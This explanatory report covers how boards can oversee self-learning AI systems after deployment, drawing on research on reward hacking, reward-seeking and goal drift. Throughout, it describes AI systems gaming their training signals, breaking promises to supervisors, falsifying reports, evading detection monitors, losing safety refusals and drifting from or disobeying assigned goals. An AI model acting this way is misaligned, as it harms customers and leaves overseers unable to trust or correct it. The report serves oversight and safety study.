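# How boards can oversee whether a self-learning AI system keeps to its intended objectives after deployment

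## What changes in an AI system after release, and who answers for it?

A self-learning system is an AI system whose behaviour changes after release because experience updates its weights, memory, tools or workflow. Companies use these systems to answer customers, suggest code to programmers and make small decisions that employees used to make. Board oversight means making sure that the system keeps to its intended objective for as long as it runs. The intended objective is what the company wants the system to achieve, stated precisely enough for someone to check. Ordinary software changes when a programmer edits the code, and the company can test each edit, but a self-learning system can change between board meetings without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

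### Models, agents and rewards

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a customer's message, into an output, such as a reply. The numbers inside that function are its weights. A large language model, which produces text, has billions of weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs score better on some measure. When training stops, the weights stay as they are, and the model can serve millions of people without learning from them.

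*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that combine a model with tools, memory and reasoning to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A tool might be a search function or access to the payments system. The memory stores notes that the agent can consult later. An agent also has a workflow, which sets the order of steps, and a prompt, which is a standing set of instructions sent to the model with every request.

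In reinforcement learning, a model tries varied actions, each action receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure then makes high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The company's wishes enter this procedure only through the reward. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains the method for a product that suggests a programmer's next edit. In its simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion's average score is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is above 25%. So the model learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that.

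Updates train a system to increase a measured quantity, its training signal, which stands in for the intended objective but may match it poorly. In an invented example, a retailer runs an AI agent, the refund agent, that looks up orders and grants or refuses refund claims. Its intended objective is to grant every refund owed and no others. Measuring that directly would require someone to work out whether each refund was owed, which is the work the agent was meant to save. The retailer therefore updates the agent using a count of cases closed with no follow-up from the customer within seven days. Customers who got the right answer mostly don't follow up, but neither do customers who got money they weren't owed, or some who were owed a refund, didn't get it and gave up.

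Real companies count silence in much the same way. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, records an "automated resolution" after 72 hours of inactivity in a bot conversation, provided an AI check has found the bot's answer relevant and the exchange ended in one of several approved ways. Zendesk uses that count for billing, not for training. *Autonomous Resolution*, from its competitor Intercom, defines a "soft" resolution as one where the customer leaves without asking for more help, while a "hard" one usually needs the customer's explicit confirmation. VentureBeat reports that Intercom uses the real outcomes of support cases for reinforcement learning, which makes it similar to the invented retailer.

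### How a system changes after release

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of several hundred papers, sorts the changeable parts of an agent into weights, memory, tools and skills, and workflow. A board has as much reason to care about two other changes that come from outside the agent's own learning. The supplier can replace the model, and the conditions in which the system operates can change even if the system does not.

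The most direct way to change a system after release is to update its weights from live use. Cursor, the company behind the code-suggestion product above, does this with one of its models and releases a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Most providers instead train on fixed collections of data or on the work of paid labellers, and release a new model every few months.

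Some AI systems change more slowly because their developers retrain them in batches. Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, runs on models that the company trains on past customer conversations, with identifying details removed. Intercom credits version 2.0 of its main model with 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than version 1.0. The weights stay fixed between releases, so a company can test each new version against the old one before releasing it.

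An agent can also learn with its weights frozen, by accumulating notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this by giving a fixed model an external memory of corrections from earlier cases. The agent could already search the complete set of company policies, so any gain came from the memory. With the stronger of the two models tested, the share of tasks completed on a single attempt rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Consumer assistants such as Anthropic's Claude also carry memories from one conversation to the next. For the refund agent, a note from one awkward case ("customers with cracked screens will take store credit") could affect how it handles hundreds of later ones.

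Prompts and workflows can change automatically too. LinkedIn's customer-support agent ran on a rented model, GPT-4o-mini, whose weights LinkedIn did not change. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program generates a population of candidate prompts, scores each on test cases, then recombines and varies the best, typically once a week. In a two-week randomised test on live traffic, the new arrangement as a whole raised the share of questions settled without a human by 9.0 percentage points and the accuracy of routing by 30.6 points. Wang and colleagues note that a new prompt often works like a change of policy, since it can alter when a case goes to a human or how cautious the agent is, though a director might easily take it for technical housekeeping.

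A supplier can also change the model behind an AI system. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* describes how the company moved its customers' service agent from versions of GPT to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 and then to its own model. One large gaming company saw its resolution rate rise from 68% to 75% overnight, although it had changed nothing itself.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tracked model replacements for 13 months. The experiment asked models from several providers to act as a venture investor, varying the founder's name and university but keeping the business pitch the same. Of the four models tested in September 2025, providers had retired two a year later and withdrawn a third from the route Facchini used to access it. The fourth kept its name, but its pattern of bias differed significantly, and the extra money it awarded to founders from elite universities had shrunk to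 about four fifths of the earlier amount. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The preference for founders from elite universities was 0.41 standard deviations in the older model and 0.61 in the newer one. Google disclosed the switch on its website, but nothing in the model's replies indicated it. If an agent has a memory, replacing its model also means that the new model works from notes another model wrote. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) therefore recommends testing the new model on the existing memory before relying on it.

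In the last case, an agent starts making mistakes without any change to the agent itself. Suppose the retailer extends its returns period from 30 days to 60 and nobody updates the refund agent. Refusing a return on day 45 was correct under the old policy but is now wrong, although the agent's weights, notes and instructions are the same. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for rebuilding LinkedIn's agent, since products launch, help pages appear and disappear, and an assistant that nobody maintains keeps giving outdated advice.

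The best count of how common each kind of change is comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents between April and November 2025. Fourteen teams used off-the-shelf models without adjusting the weights, five trained the model further on example answers, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. In their wider survey, 9% of deployed systems had prompts that a program had optimised. The researchers found participants largely through their own networks, and they warn against treating the figures, which are now a year old, as fixed rates. Still, Chen and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe the weights of deployed language models as typically fixed. Seventeen of the 20 agents ran on suppliers' closed models, so a company in 2026 is far more likely to have a supplier replace its model, or to see its own business change, than to have a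 model that learns from its customers by the hour.

### Three kinds of drift

Any of these changes may be harmless. A board needs to know what has changed, and the word "drift" can mean three separate things.

Data drift is a change in the cases the system receives. For example, the refund agent gets three times as many claims for unwanted gifts after Christmas. If it settles them as accurately as it settled everything else, data drift is the only kind of drift that has occurred.

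Performance drift is a change in how well the system does its task, whatever the cause. For example, the agent might normally get 40 claims wrong in every 1,000, then get 90 wrong after the supplier replaces its model with one that misreads dates on photographed receipts. The errors affect both customers who were owed money and customers who weren't. The claims are the same as before, and nothing suggests that the agent now works towards a different objective.

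Goal drift is a lasting shift in behaviour from the assigned objective towards another. Suppose that after several updates the agent still gets 40 claims in 1,000 wrong on the same mix of claims, so its accuracy remains 96%, but the errors now follow a pattern. The agent pays insistent customers who are owed nothing and refuses quiet ones who are owed a refund. Its behaviour has shifted towards preventing follow-ups, and a report that covers only accuracy would not show this change.

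That last example is invented, but its arithmetic is realistic. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) examines updates that change a model's answers outside the area they were meant for. A medical update might change a tenth of the model's legal answers and still pass every accuracy test, if the new answers are right as often as the old ones. The paper reports such accuracy-neutral changes in its own medical and legal updates and in ten publicly available models. These changes aren't in themselves goal drift, but they show that a model's behaviour can change considerably while its average accuracy stays the same.

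*RADE* (2026) proposes detecting such movement by running the same requests through two successive versions and recording how often the outcomes differ. This rate is D = Pr[g<sub>t</sub>(x) ≠ g<sub>t+1</sub>(x)], where g<sub>t</sub>(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x. If the refund agent's 40 old errors and 40 new ones fall on different claims, the outcomes differ on 80 claims in 1,000, so D is 8% although accuracy hasn't changed. D doesn't show whether the change is bad, but reviewers can read those 80 claims to judge.

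### Who answers for it

Larger companies usually divide the control of a serious risk among four groups, and the same division fits a self-learning system.

The board sets limits and supervises. For the refund agent, the board decides whether the agent may refuse a claim without involving a human, how much it may pay out, and how many wrongful refusals the company will accept. The board then asks for evidence that the agent keeps to those limits. Directors' legal duties also bear on this supervision. Executives run the system, and one named executive, perhaps the head of customer service, should be responsible for it. That person writes down the intended objective, chooses the training signal, approves updates and explains any failures.

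Risk staff challenge the executives' choices. The standard is effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force a change. They might ask why the retailer waits seven days for a follow-up rather than thirty, or why a refused customer's silence counts as a success. Independence matters because the head of customer service probably looks better when cases close quickly. Internal audit, which reports to the board, checks whether the tests took place before each update, whether the records exist, and whether the risk staff have ever stopped anything. Auditors who designed the tests would be checking their own work. A small retailer won't have four departments, but it can at least make sure that the person whose results depend on the training signal isn't the only one checking it.

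This division is borrowed from the control of other risks, and its details are unsettled for AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, lists "who monitors?" among the questions still open. The report draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers.

It is hardest to establish what has changed in an AI system, and who answers for it, when a company buys the system, because the buyer and the developer each hold information the other would need. The developer decides when the model changes, keeps the earlier versions and can inspect them, while the buyer usually can do none of this. One participant in the NIST workshops said of outside suppliers' applications that "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data", and others complained about the pace of vendors' releases.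 The developer, in turn, may not know how customers use its model unless they monitor that use and report back.

The buyer still has to account for decisions made with a model that the provider controls. Facchini, whose study centres on this mismatch, read the public terms of five model providers and one hosting company and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. Stated notice periods for established models ranged from none to six months, and they appeared in documentation that the provider can rewrite. OpenAI and Mistral each stated six months but gave three for a model in the study. The contracts let a customer leave, which helps, but a retailer that learns of a change from its own complaint figures has already made the wrong decisions.

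Many companies are both buyers and developers. LinkedIn wrote its own prompts, tests and workflow around a rented model, so it could control its own changes but had to watch for changes it didn't make. A company can avoid that dependence by running a model with openly available weights on its own machines, where the model changes only when the company decides to change it. Three of Pan and colleagues' 20 teams used open models, because of cost or regulation. A company that does this must also test and replace the model itself, and its executives can no longer blame a supplier when the agent's behaviour changes.

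## How can learning from use lead a system away from its purpose?

A system that learns from its users can get worse with each release if its training signal is a poor stand-in for the intended objective. This can happen even when the code has no faults and nobody has attacked the system.

### The update loop

Cursor's Composer model, which carries out programming tasks, can change every five hours. Jackson and colleagues describe its update loop in enough detail to follow each step.

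The current version of the model reads files, runs commands and edits code for real users, who keep or delete its edits and move on or send an annoyed message. Software in the user's editor records these responses, and Cursor's data systems convert them into rewards, which the training program uses to calculate new values for all the model's weights. Cursor runs the resulting candidate version through its test suites to check whether it has become significantly worse at anything they cover. If the results are good, Cursor releases it, and users' responses to it train the next version. Each cycle uses billions of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, because a single response is an unreliable signal. For example, a programmer might delete a good edit after a change of plan.

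The company decides what counts as good behaviour when it converts users' reactions into numbers. After that, only the tests before release, known as the release gate, can stop an update that scores well on those numbers but is bad in some other way. Cursor's gate includes CursorBench, a test suite that draws its tasks from real sessions of the company's own engineers, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The typical task requires changing 181 lines of code from a 390-character description, and it is graded on the quality of the code as well as whether it works. Because the grading doesn't depend on users' reactions, a version that had learned to please users by writing worse code could still fail, although the suite covers only behaviour that someone thought to test.

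### How the signal can rise while the objective suffers

A self-learning system's updates are designed only to increase its training signal, the score it learns from. The system therefore gets better at meeting its intended objective only to the extent that the behaviour that raises this score also serves the objective.

The refund agent shows how the two can separate. It can always ask a customer for another document, such as a receipt, a photograph of the damage or a bank statement, and sometimes it should. Suppose a case also closes when the customer never sends the document, so that seven days of silence afterwards count as a success. Let r be the share of decided claims that bring no follow-up, and g the share of customers who give up when the agent asks for another document. If the remaining customers send it and then behave as customers did before, the signal becomes:

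R = g + (1 − g)r

This is higher than r whenever anyone gives up, unless r was already 100%. Of the customers who are owed a refund, the agent pays a share u once it has their documents. Those who give up get nothing, so the share who receive their money falls from u to (1 − g)u. The results below use invented figures of 90% for r and 96% for u, with one customer in five giving up at each request.

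| Unnecessary requests per claim | R: cases counted as successes | U: owed refunds actually paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 92.0% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 61.4% |
| 3 | 94.9% | 49.2% |

The agent can learn this behaviour without anyone programming it. In some claims, it will happen to ask the customer for something unnecessary. Those claims score slightly better on average, so the update makes such requests more common. The release gate may miss the change. If the simulated customers in the retailer's tests always send whatever the agent asks for, the agent will still pay 96% of the refunds owed to them.

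Reward hacking is raising the training signal in a way that doesn't serve the intended objective. It is common in the most advanced models. Developers describe it in their own published reports on recent models, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*.

The table also illustrates Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people turn it into a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s, arguing that statistical relationships that had looked dependable broke down once policymakers tried to steer by them. For the refund agent, silence was decent evidence of a correct decision as long as the agent did nothing just to produce silence. The retailer could have checked a year of old cases, found that R and U matched closely, and approved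 the signal in good faith. But those cases came from an agent that hadn't yet trained on the signal.

The damage may also come late. Early updates might correct real mistakes, so that R and U rise together for months. Once the easy corrections run out, further gains in R might come from wearing customers down. Jackson and colleagues mention a related danger, that training can push a behaviour past the point where it helps. They consider this more likely when the data come from an older version of the system than the one being trained, which is one reason they value a short cycle. Frequent releases therefore reduce one source of error, but they also leave people less time to notice others.

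Anyone who watches only R can miss the problem when R is rising. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports on language models trained in four controlled test environments. The models learned shortcuts such as claiming too confidently that their answers were right, or altering a score field that the researchers had left accessible. In some cases the normal performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common, and some shortcuts were harder to remove once the model had learned them.

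### What happened with Composer

Cursor's account is valuable because it describes a commercial product learning from real customers and reports failures as well as gains. Cursor measured the gains in A/B tests, giving some users the new version and others the old one over the same period. It ran the tests on Composer 1.5 through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

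Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margins of error, but their results come from live use and suggest that the loop can improve a product. The results are weaker evidence about U than about R, because the first two figures measure users' reactions, which are also the source of the rewards. A model that avoided difficult edits might improve both figures while doing less of the work.

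Composer did learn to avoid difficult work, in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the instructions by which Composer reads a file or runs a command. Some calls are broken and do nothing, and Cursor originally discarded those examples from the training data. A failed attempt at a hard task therefore lowered the reward, but a broken call on the same task did not. Training made failed attempts less likely without discouraging broken calls, so Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues call this deliberate, though training could produce the same behavior without any intention on the model's part. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

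The second problem was subtler, because the behaviour involved is often desirable. Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. But part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and a bad edit could lower the reward. A question carried no such risk because there was no code to judge. A quirk in the reward function meant that asking kept this advantage however many questions Composer asked, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking about them. Without intervention, the rate at which Composer edited code would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

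A coding assistant that asks questions and writes no code is useless, but no single question would have looked wrong to a reviewer. The fault showed up only in how often it asked questions across many conversations. The same would be true of the refund agent, because each request for a receipt could look like reasonable caution.

A system can also develop unintended habits when it is trained without users. Cursor trained Composer 2 by reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, and the company saw the model begin to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or come to rely on the command line for everything. Cursor watched for such behaviour and occasionally added rewards to counter it. It also penalised the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. As these corrections accumulate, an executive who approved the original training signal may no longer know exactly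 what the system is learning to maximise.

### Do real users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but they argue that it is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real programmers object when their work doesn't get done. Each hack therefore gives the company a bug report it can use to repair its training. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is correct, but the argument depends on that condition, which the reward failed to meet in both of Cursor's cases.

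The argument is strongest for code, because a programmer can run the program and see that Composer has asked a third question when it should have fixed the bug. Even here, users don't seem to have been enough to catch these problems. Jackson and colleagues say monitoring caught the clarifying questions, and they don't explain how they found the broken tool calls, which Cursor's own data system had been discarding.

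Programmers also can't easily report harms that take a long time to appear. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security hole that an attacker finds six months later can't affect the reward for the edit that created it. Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning after several hours to judge a complete result. That should make each reaction more informative, but it still won't reflect faults that take months to appear.

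Each of the retailer's customers sees only their own claim, so they can't tell whether the third document was necessary or whether thousands of other people received the same request. Some will suspect that the agent is stalling. If they complain, the retailer learns something. If they give up, the training signal records a success, which reinforces the hack even though these are the customers it harms most.

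Users can see other failures but have no reason to object to them, as when a customer receives money that wasn't owed. People also don't reliably give flattering responses lower ratings, and flattery became a problem after OpenAI's 2025 update to its GPT-4o model.

Whether users will expose a hack depends on whether they bear the harm, can recognise it, and would react in a way that lowers R. Composer's users meet these conditions for most everyday failures. The refund agent's customers often don't, so the retailer would have to look for hacks itself, for example by examining a random sample of cases that closed after a request for documents went unanswered.

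Finding a hack doesn't always stop it either. Cursor closed two loopholes by changing how it calculated the reward, and those repairs seem to have worked. Another common approach is to penalise any cheating that an automated monitor detects during training. Hu and colleagues warn that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, so a monitor that was useful early in training may later miss most cheating. Their method confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In their experiments, it also prevented hacks that the monitors couldn't detect, though they tested only small models and simple monitors.

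### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can learn to issue broken tool calls without any notion that a grader, an automated process, is scoring its outputs. It could also learn the more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and then doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves identically to one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

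The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated following developers' wishes from seeking reward by changing what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training and made two copies of each. They then trained each copy on a different set of invented documents, such as articles and textbooks. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second set reversed these preferences. A model guided only by its developers' wishes should become more honest after training on the first set, and a reward-seeking model should become less honest.

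In the main honesty test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to complete a programming task. A checkpoint from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The difference between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar result from a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

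Højmark and colleagues tested whether the later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any authority, using 14 evaluations on harmless matters of coding style. The influence of the grader's preference tended to grow during training, but the results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between other authorities, such as the user and a fictional EU regulation. They also applied the method to a model that another group had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

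The study shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend more on what it believes the grader rewards. This is a reason to examine models during training as well as after they go on sale, and a company that rents a model has to rely on its supplier to do that. The 87% is not an estimate of how often a commercial product breaks promises, because the checkpoints came from a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training, and OpenAI never released them. The study also did not involve a system learning from customers.

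The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. A small project on a different model can't overturn the o3 result, but it is some evidence that this kind of training doesn't automatically lead to reward-seeking.

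Whether such a habit spreads in a training run depends partly on whether it brings more reward than the alternatives. Suppose a share p of a model's attempts show some trait, and that these attempts receive an average reward of a while the others receive b. In a simplified model, training changes p at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(a − b). If a is larger than b, the trait spreads whether or not anyone wanted it, though slowly at first while it is rare.

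Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. For a fixed amount of computing, the framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader wants can help an agent on any task, while a trick with refund documents helps only on refunds. If this is right, general reward-seeking is mainly a concern for large developers, who train on a huge variety of tasks. We can infer that a retailer that updates an agent on refund claims alone has more reason to worry about tricks specific to those claims. The framework explains training pressures in general and does not measure how far any deployed product has moved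 from its purpose.

The same pressures could also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that call for truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, to study whether those traits carry over to tasks outside the training.

### Damage to behaviour that nobody scored

Learning can also erode behaviour that R doesn't measure at all. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of experiments on this, covering changes to an agent's model, workflow, tools and memory. It defines "misevolution" as an agent's self-improvement going wrong in ways nobody intended.

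Researchers examined systems that generate their own training tasks. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model alternates between setting coding problems and solving them. The researchers measured how safely models responded to harmful requests before and after such training, and every model responded less safely afterwards. When they repeated the training on two small models for 200 steps, testing every ten, safety declined gradually throughout. The decline occurred even when the practice problems contained nothing harmful. After training, a separate agent that operates a computer no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing websites. Extra safety training afterwards helped only a little, raising one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. These were openly available models in a laboratory, with no release gate to reject a bad update.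 A company could well catch the same decline, but only if it tests whether the system still refuses harmful requests after updates that seem unrelated to refusals.

The workflow experiment began with an agent that wrote each program in a single step. An automatic procedure then revised the workflow 20 times to improve its scores on ordinary coding problems. The winning design produced three answers and combined them. The agent's refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous. Adding an instruction to pay attention to safety raised the rate only to 13.1%.

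To test how agents make and reuse tools, Shao and colleagues gave them two related tasks in a row, so that a tool the agent wrote for the first could be reused in the second, where security mattered. Across 25 such cases and eight models, the agents behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the time, though telling it to check for safety first raised that to 69.0%. These figures are alarming, but they are evidence of careless security more than of a change of objective, because the agents may have been just as careless at the start.

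The memory experiments come closest to the refund agent. In the first, a coding agent built on a large open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds solving software problems and noting which strategies had worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without those notes, but only 54.4% with them. For the second, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they had earned. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that matched past successes but harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the memories. The researchers designed the histories to encourage these choices, so the percentage doesn't predict how often they would occur in a working business. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules lowered the average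 rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Shao and colleagues also let a customer-service agent's memory build up by itself, while the model's weights stayed fixed. The agent handled 100 rounds of simulated conversations, and the researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly deteriorated. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund in the preceding ten rounds and received a high rating for it, after which it began to associate refunds with high ratings.

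## Can a system lose its goal without being retrained?

The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues tested came to favour refunds after its memory stored a highly rated one, although its weights stayed fixed. The record of an agent's current task can be enough to shift its behaviour in this way, even if the agent has no lasting memory.

A language model retains nothing between calls. At every step, the surrounding software resends the whole record: the prompt that states the objective, the messages received since, the results of each tool call, and the model's earlier replies. This record is the model's context, and the next output depends on all of it. The objective makes up much of the context at the start of a task, but a few hundred steps later it is one paragraph at the top of a very long document that mostly shows what the agent has been doing. Language models readily continue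 patterns in their context, so a long run of one kind of decision can make another of the same kind more likely.

Suppose the refund agent works through a day's queue in a single session. If it has asked the last thirty customers for a second document, it may continue the pattern with the next one, whether or not the claim requires it. Clearing the context stops this, unless the agent has saved the practice in its notes. But pre-release tests that use only short, fresh sessions can't reveal behaviour that appears late in a long one.

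### The stock-trading test

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built the test that later studies of goal drift have borrowed. An agent manages an invented fund's portfolio and is told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Shares that serve one objective work against the other, so each purchase shows which objective the agent is following. The researchers then add pressure, such as news of more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but never tell the agent to change its objective.

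The researchers tested four models, with 20 runs per condition. All four drifted under pressure when the prompt only stated the objective. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced the drift in every case. In a harder version, the researchers told the agent to pursue the opposite objective temporarily, then return to the real one by itself once the fund reached a target. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary objective, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64.

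Arike and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. A later survey, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), describes this as detectable drift "after about 100,000 interactions", which gets the unit wrong and nearly reverses the finding. In the original study, 64 steps took up just over 90,000 tokens, so 100,000 tokens is about 70 steps. A director who relied on the survey might think that drift takes years to appear, but the weakest model drifted after 16 steps.

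Length alone doesn't seem to cause the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced only the agent's own past replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that the agents were copying their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind that explanation weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. Results from another simulation, Vending-Bench, also suggest that length alone isn't the cause. Its agents run a vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens, and every model has some runs that collapse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, notes that these collapses have no clear connection with the context filling up.

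### What newer models inherit

Arike's team advised against using their test to compare future models, because it was already too easy for the best model they tested. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) confirmed this, then found a way to make newer models fail. They retested GPT-4o mini alongside GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the last two with and without "thinking", the setting in which a model reasons at length before it acts.

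Their goal-drift score at step t is:

GD<sub>t</sub> = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / B

The score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/B, where S is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in shares that work against it, and B is the total budget, including earlier investments. It runs from 0 (full adherence) to 1 (complete drift). With 80% of the budget in goal-aligned shares and 20% in the others, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.2. If the agent has invested everything, the score equals the fraction of the budget in shares that work against the goal. Arike's score instead compared purchases over a whole run with those of an agent under no pressure, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable.

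In the first experiment, agents had to maximise profit for 30 steps under pressure to go green. Each model completed ten runs, each with a different random seed that determined the shares on offer and the messages the agent received. Every model except GPT-4o mini scored zero throughout, apart from small fluctuations.

The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, gave the full record to each newer model, and had it trade for ten more steps. The instructions were still to maximise profit and ignore emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted in their own runs, adopted GPT-4o mini's behaviour and generally took it further. In one run Qwen3-235B wrote of "our commitment to sustainability", though its instructions contained none. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble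 returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the instructed goal.

The agents failed more subtly when they had to minimise emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then switch to pursuing profit. Most newer models noticed when to switch, but when they took over from GPT-4o mini, many put new money into the most profitable shares and kept the low-emission shares they had inherited. After the 32-step version, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to a score of zero within ten steps. An agent that invests 10% of its budget perfectly but leaves 90% in the old shares scores 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.9) = 0.9, even though its latest decision was right.

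Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the prompt told agents to use their whole budget, including money they could free by selling. Some of it may be confusion about the instructions, because in the pressure experiment GPT-5 mini recovered fully from GPT-4o mini's record only when the prompt spelled out that old investments counted. Either way, the portfolio continued to serve the old objective. After a change of policy, the refund agent could similarly decide every new claim correctly but leave last month's wrongful refusals in place, where a review of new decisions wouldn't find them.

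Changing the prompt halfway through a task doesn't always redirect the model either. When the researchers switched the stated goal from profit to emissions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before, while the GPT and Gemini models changed course. An ordinary test of obedience would not have predicted these results. When a user contradicted the prompt, the Gemini models mostly followed the user and Qwen3-235B mostly followed the prompt, yet Qwen3-235B was among the models most prone to inheriting drift.

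A second setting gave milder results. Agents ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room and were told to put insured patients first, but they also received messages that reported deaths and threatened bad publicity. The score was the number of patient pairs in the wrong order divided by the maximum possible. Each experiment had five runs, and most newer models resisted the pressure. Among the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. The models may have recovered more easily because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

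The hospital test also shows why a drift score needs interpretation. The score measures departure from instructions, whether or not the instructions are good, and an agent that "drifts" in this test treats the sickest patients first. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with programming agents. GPT-5 mini was told to skip a security check to save time, while comments in the code gave reasons for keeping it. The model obeyed at first, but by the ninth of twelve tasks it was disobeying in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed the same instruction.

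All these agents worked in simulations that forced them to choose between two opposed goals, which few real jobs do. Menon's team used ten runs or fewer per experiment, and every model in the main takeover experiment inherited the same record. Newer models have replaced those tested since the experiments ended in February 2026, so the ranking is little help to a company choosing a model now. The inheritance effect deserves more weight than the ranking, because Arike and colleagues had already seen signs of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares when it continued its own record, but sometimes did when it continued GPT-4o mini's.

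### When a rule drops out of the context

The goal stayed in the context throughout those experiments, but it may not in a long task, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the record grows too long, the software usually replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether models still follow a rule after compaction. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in the context. After one summary, they broke it in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

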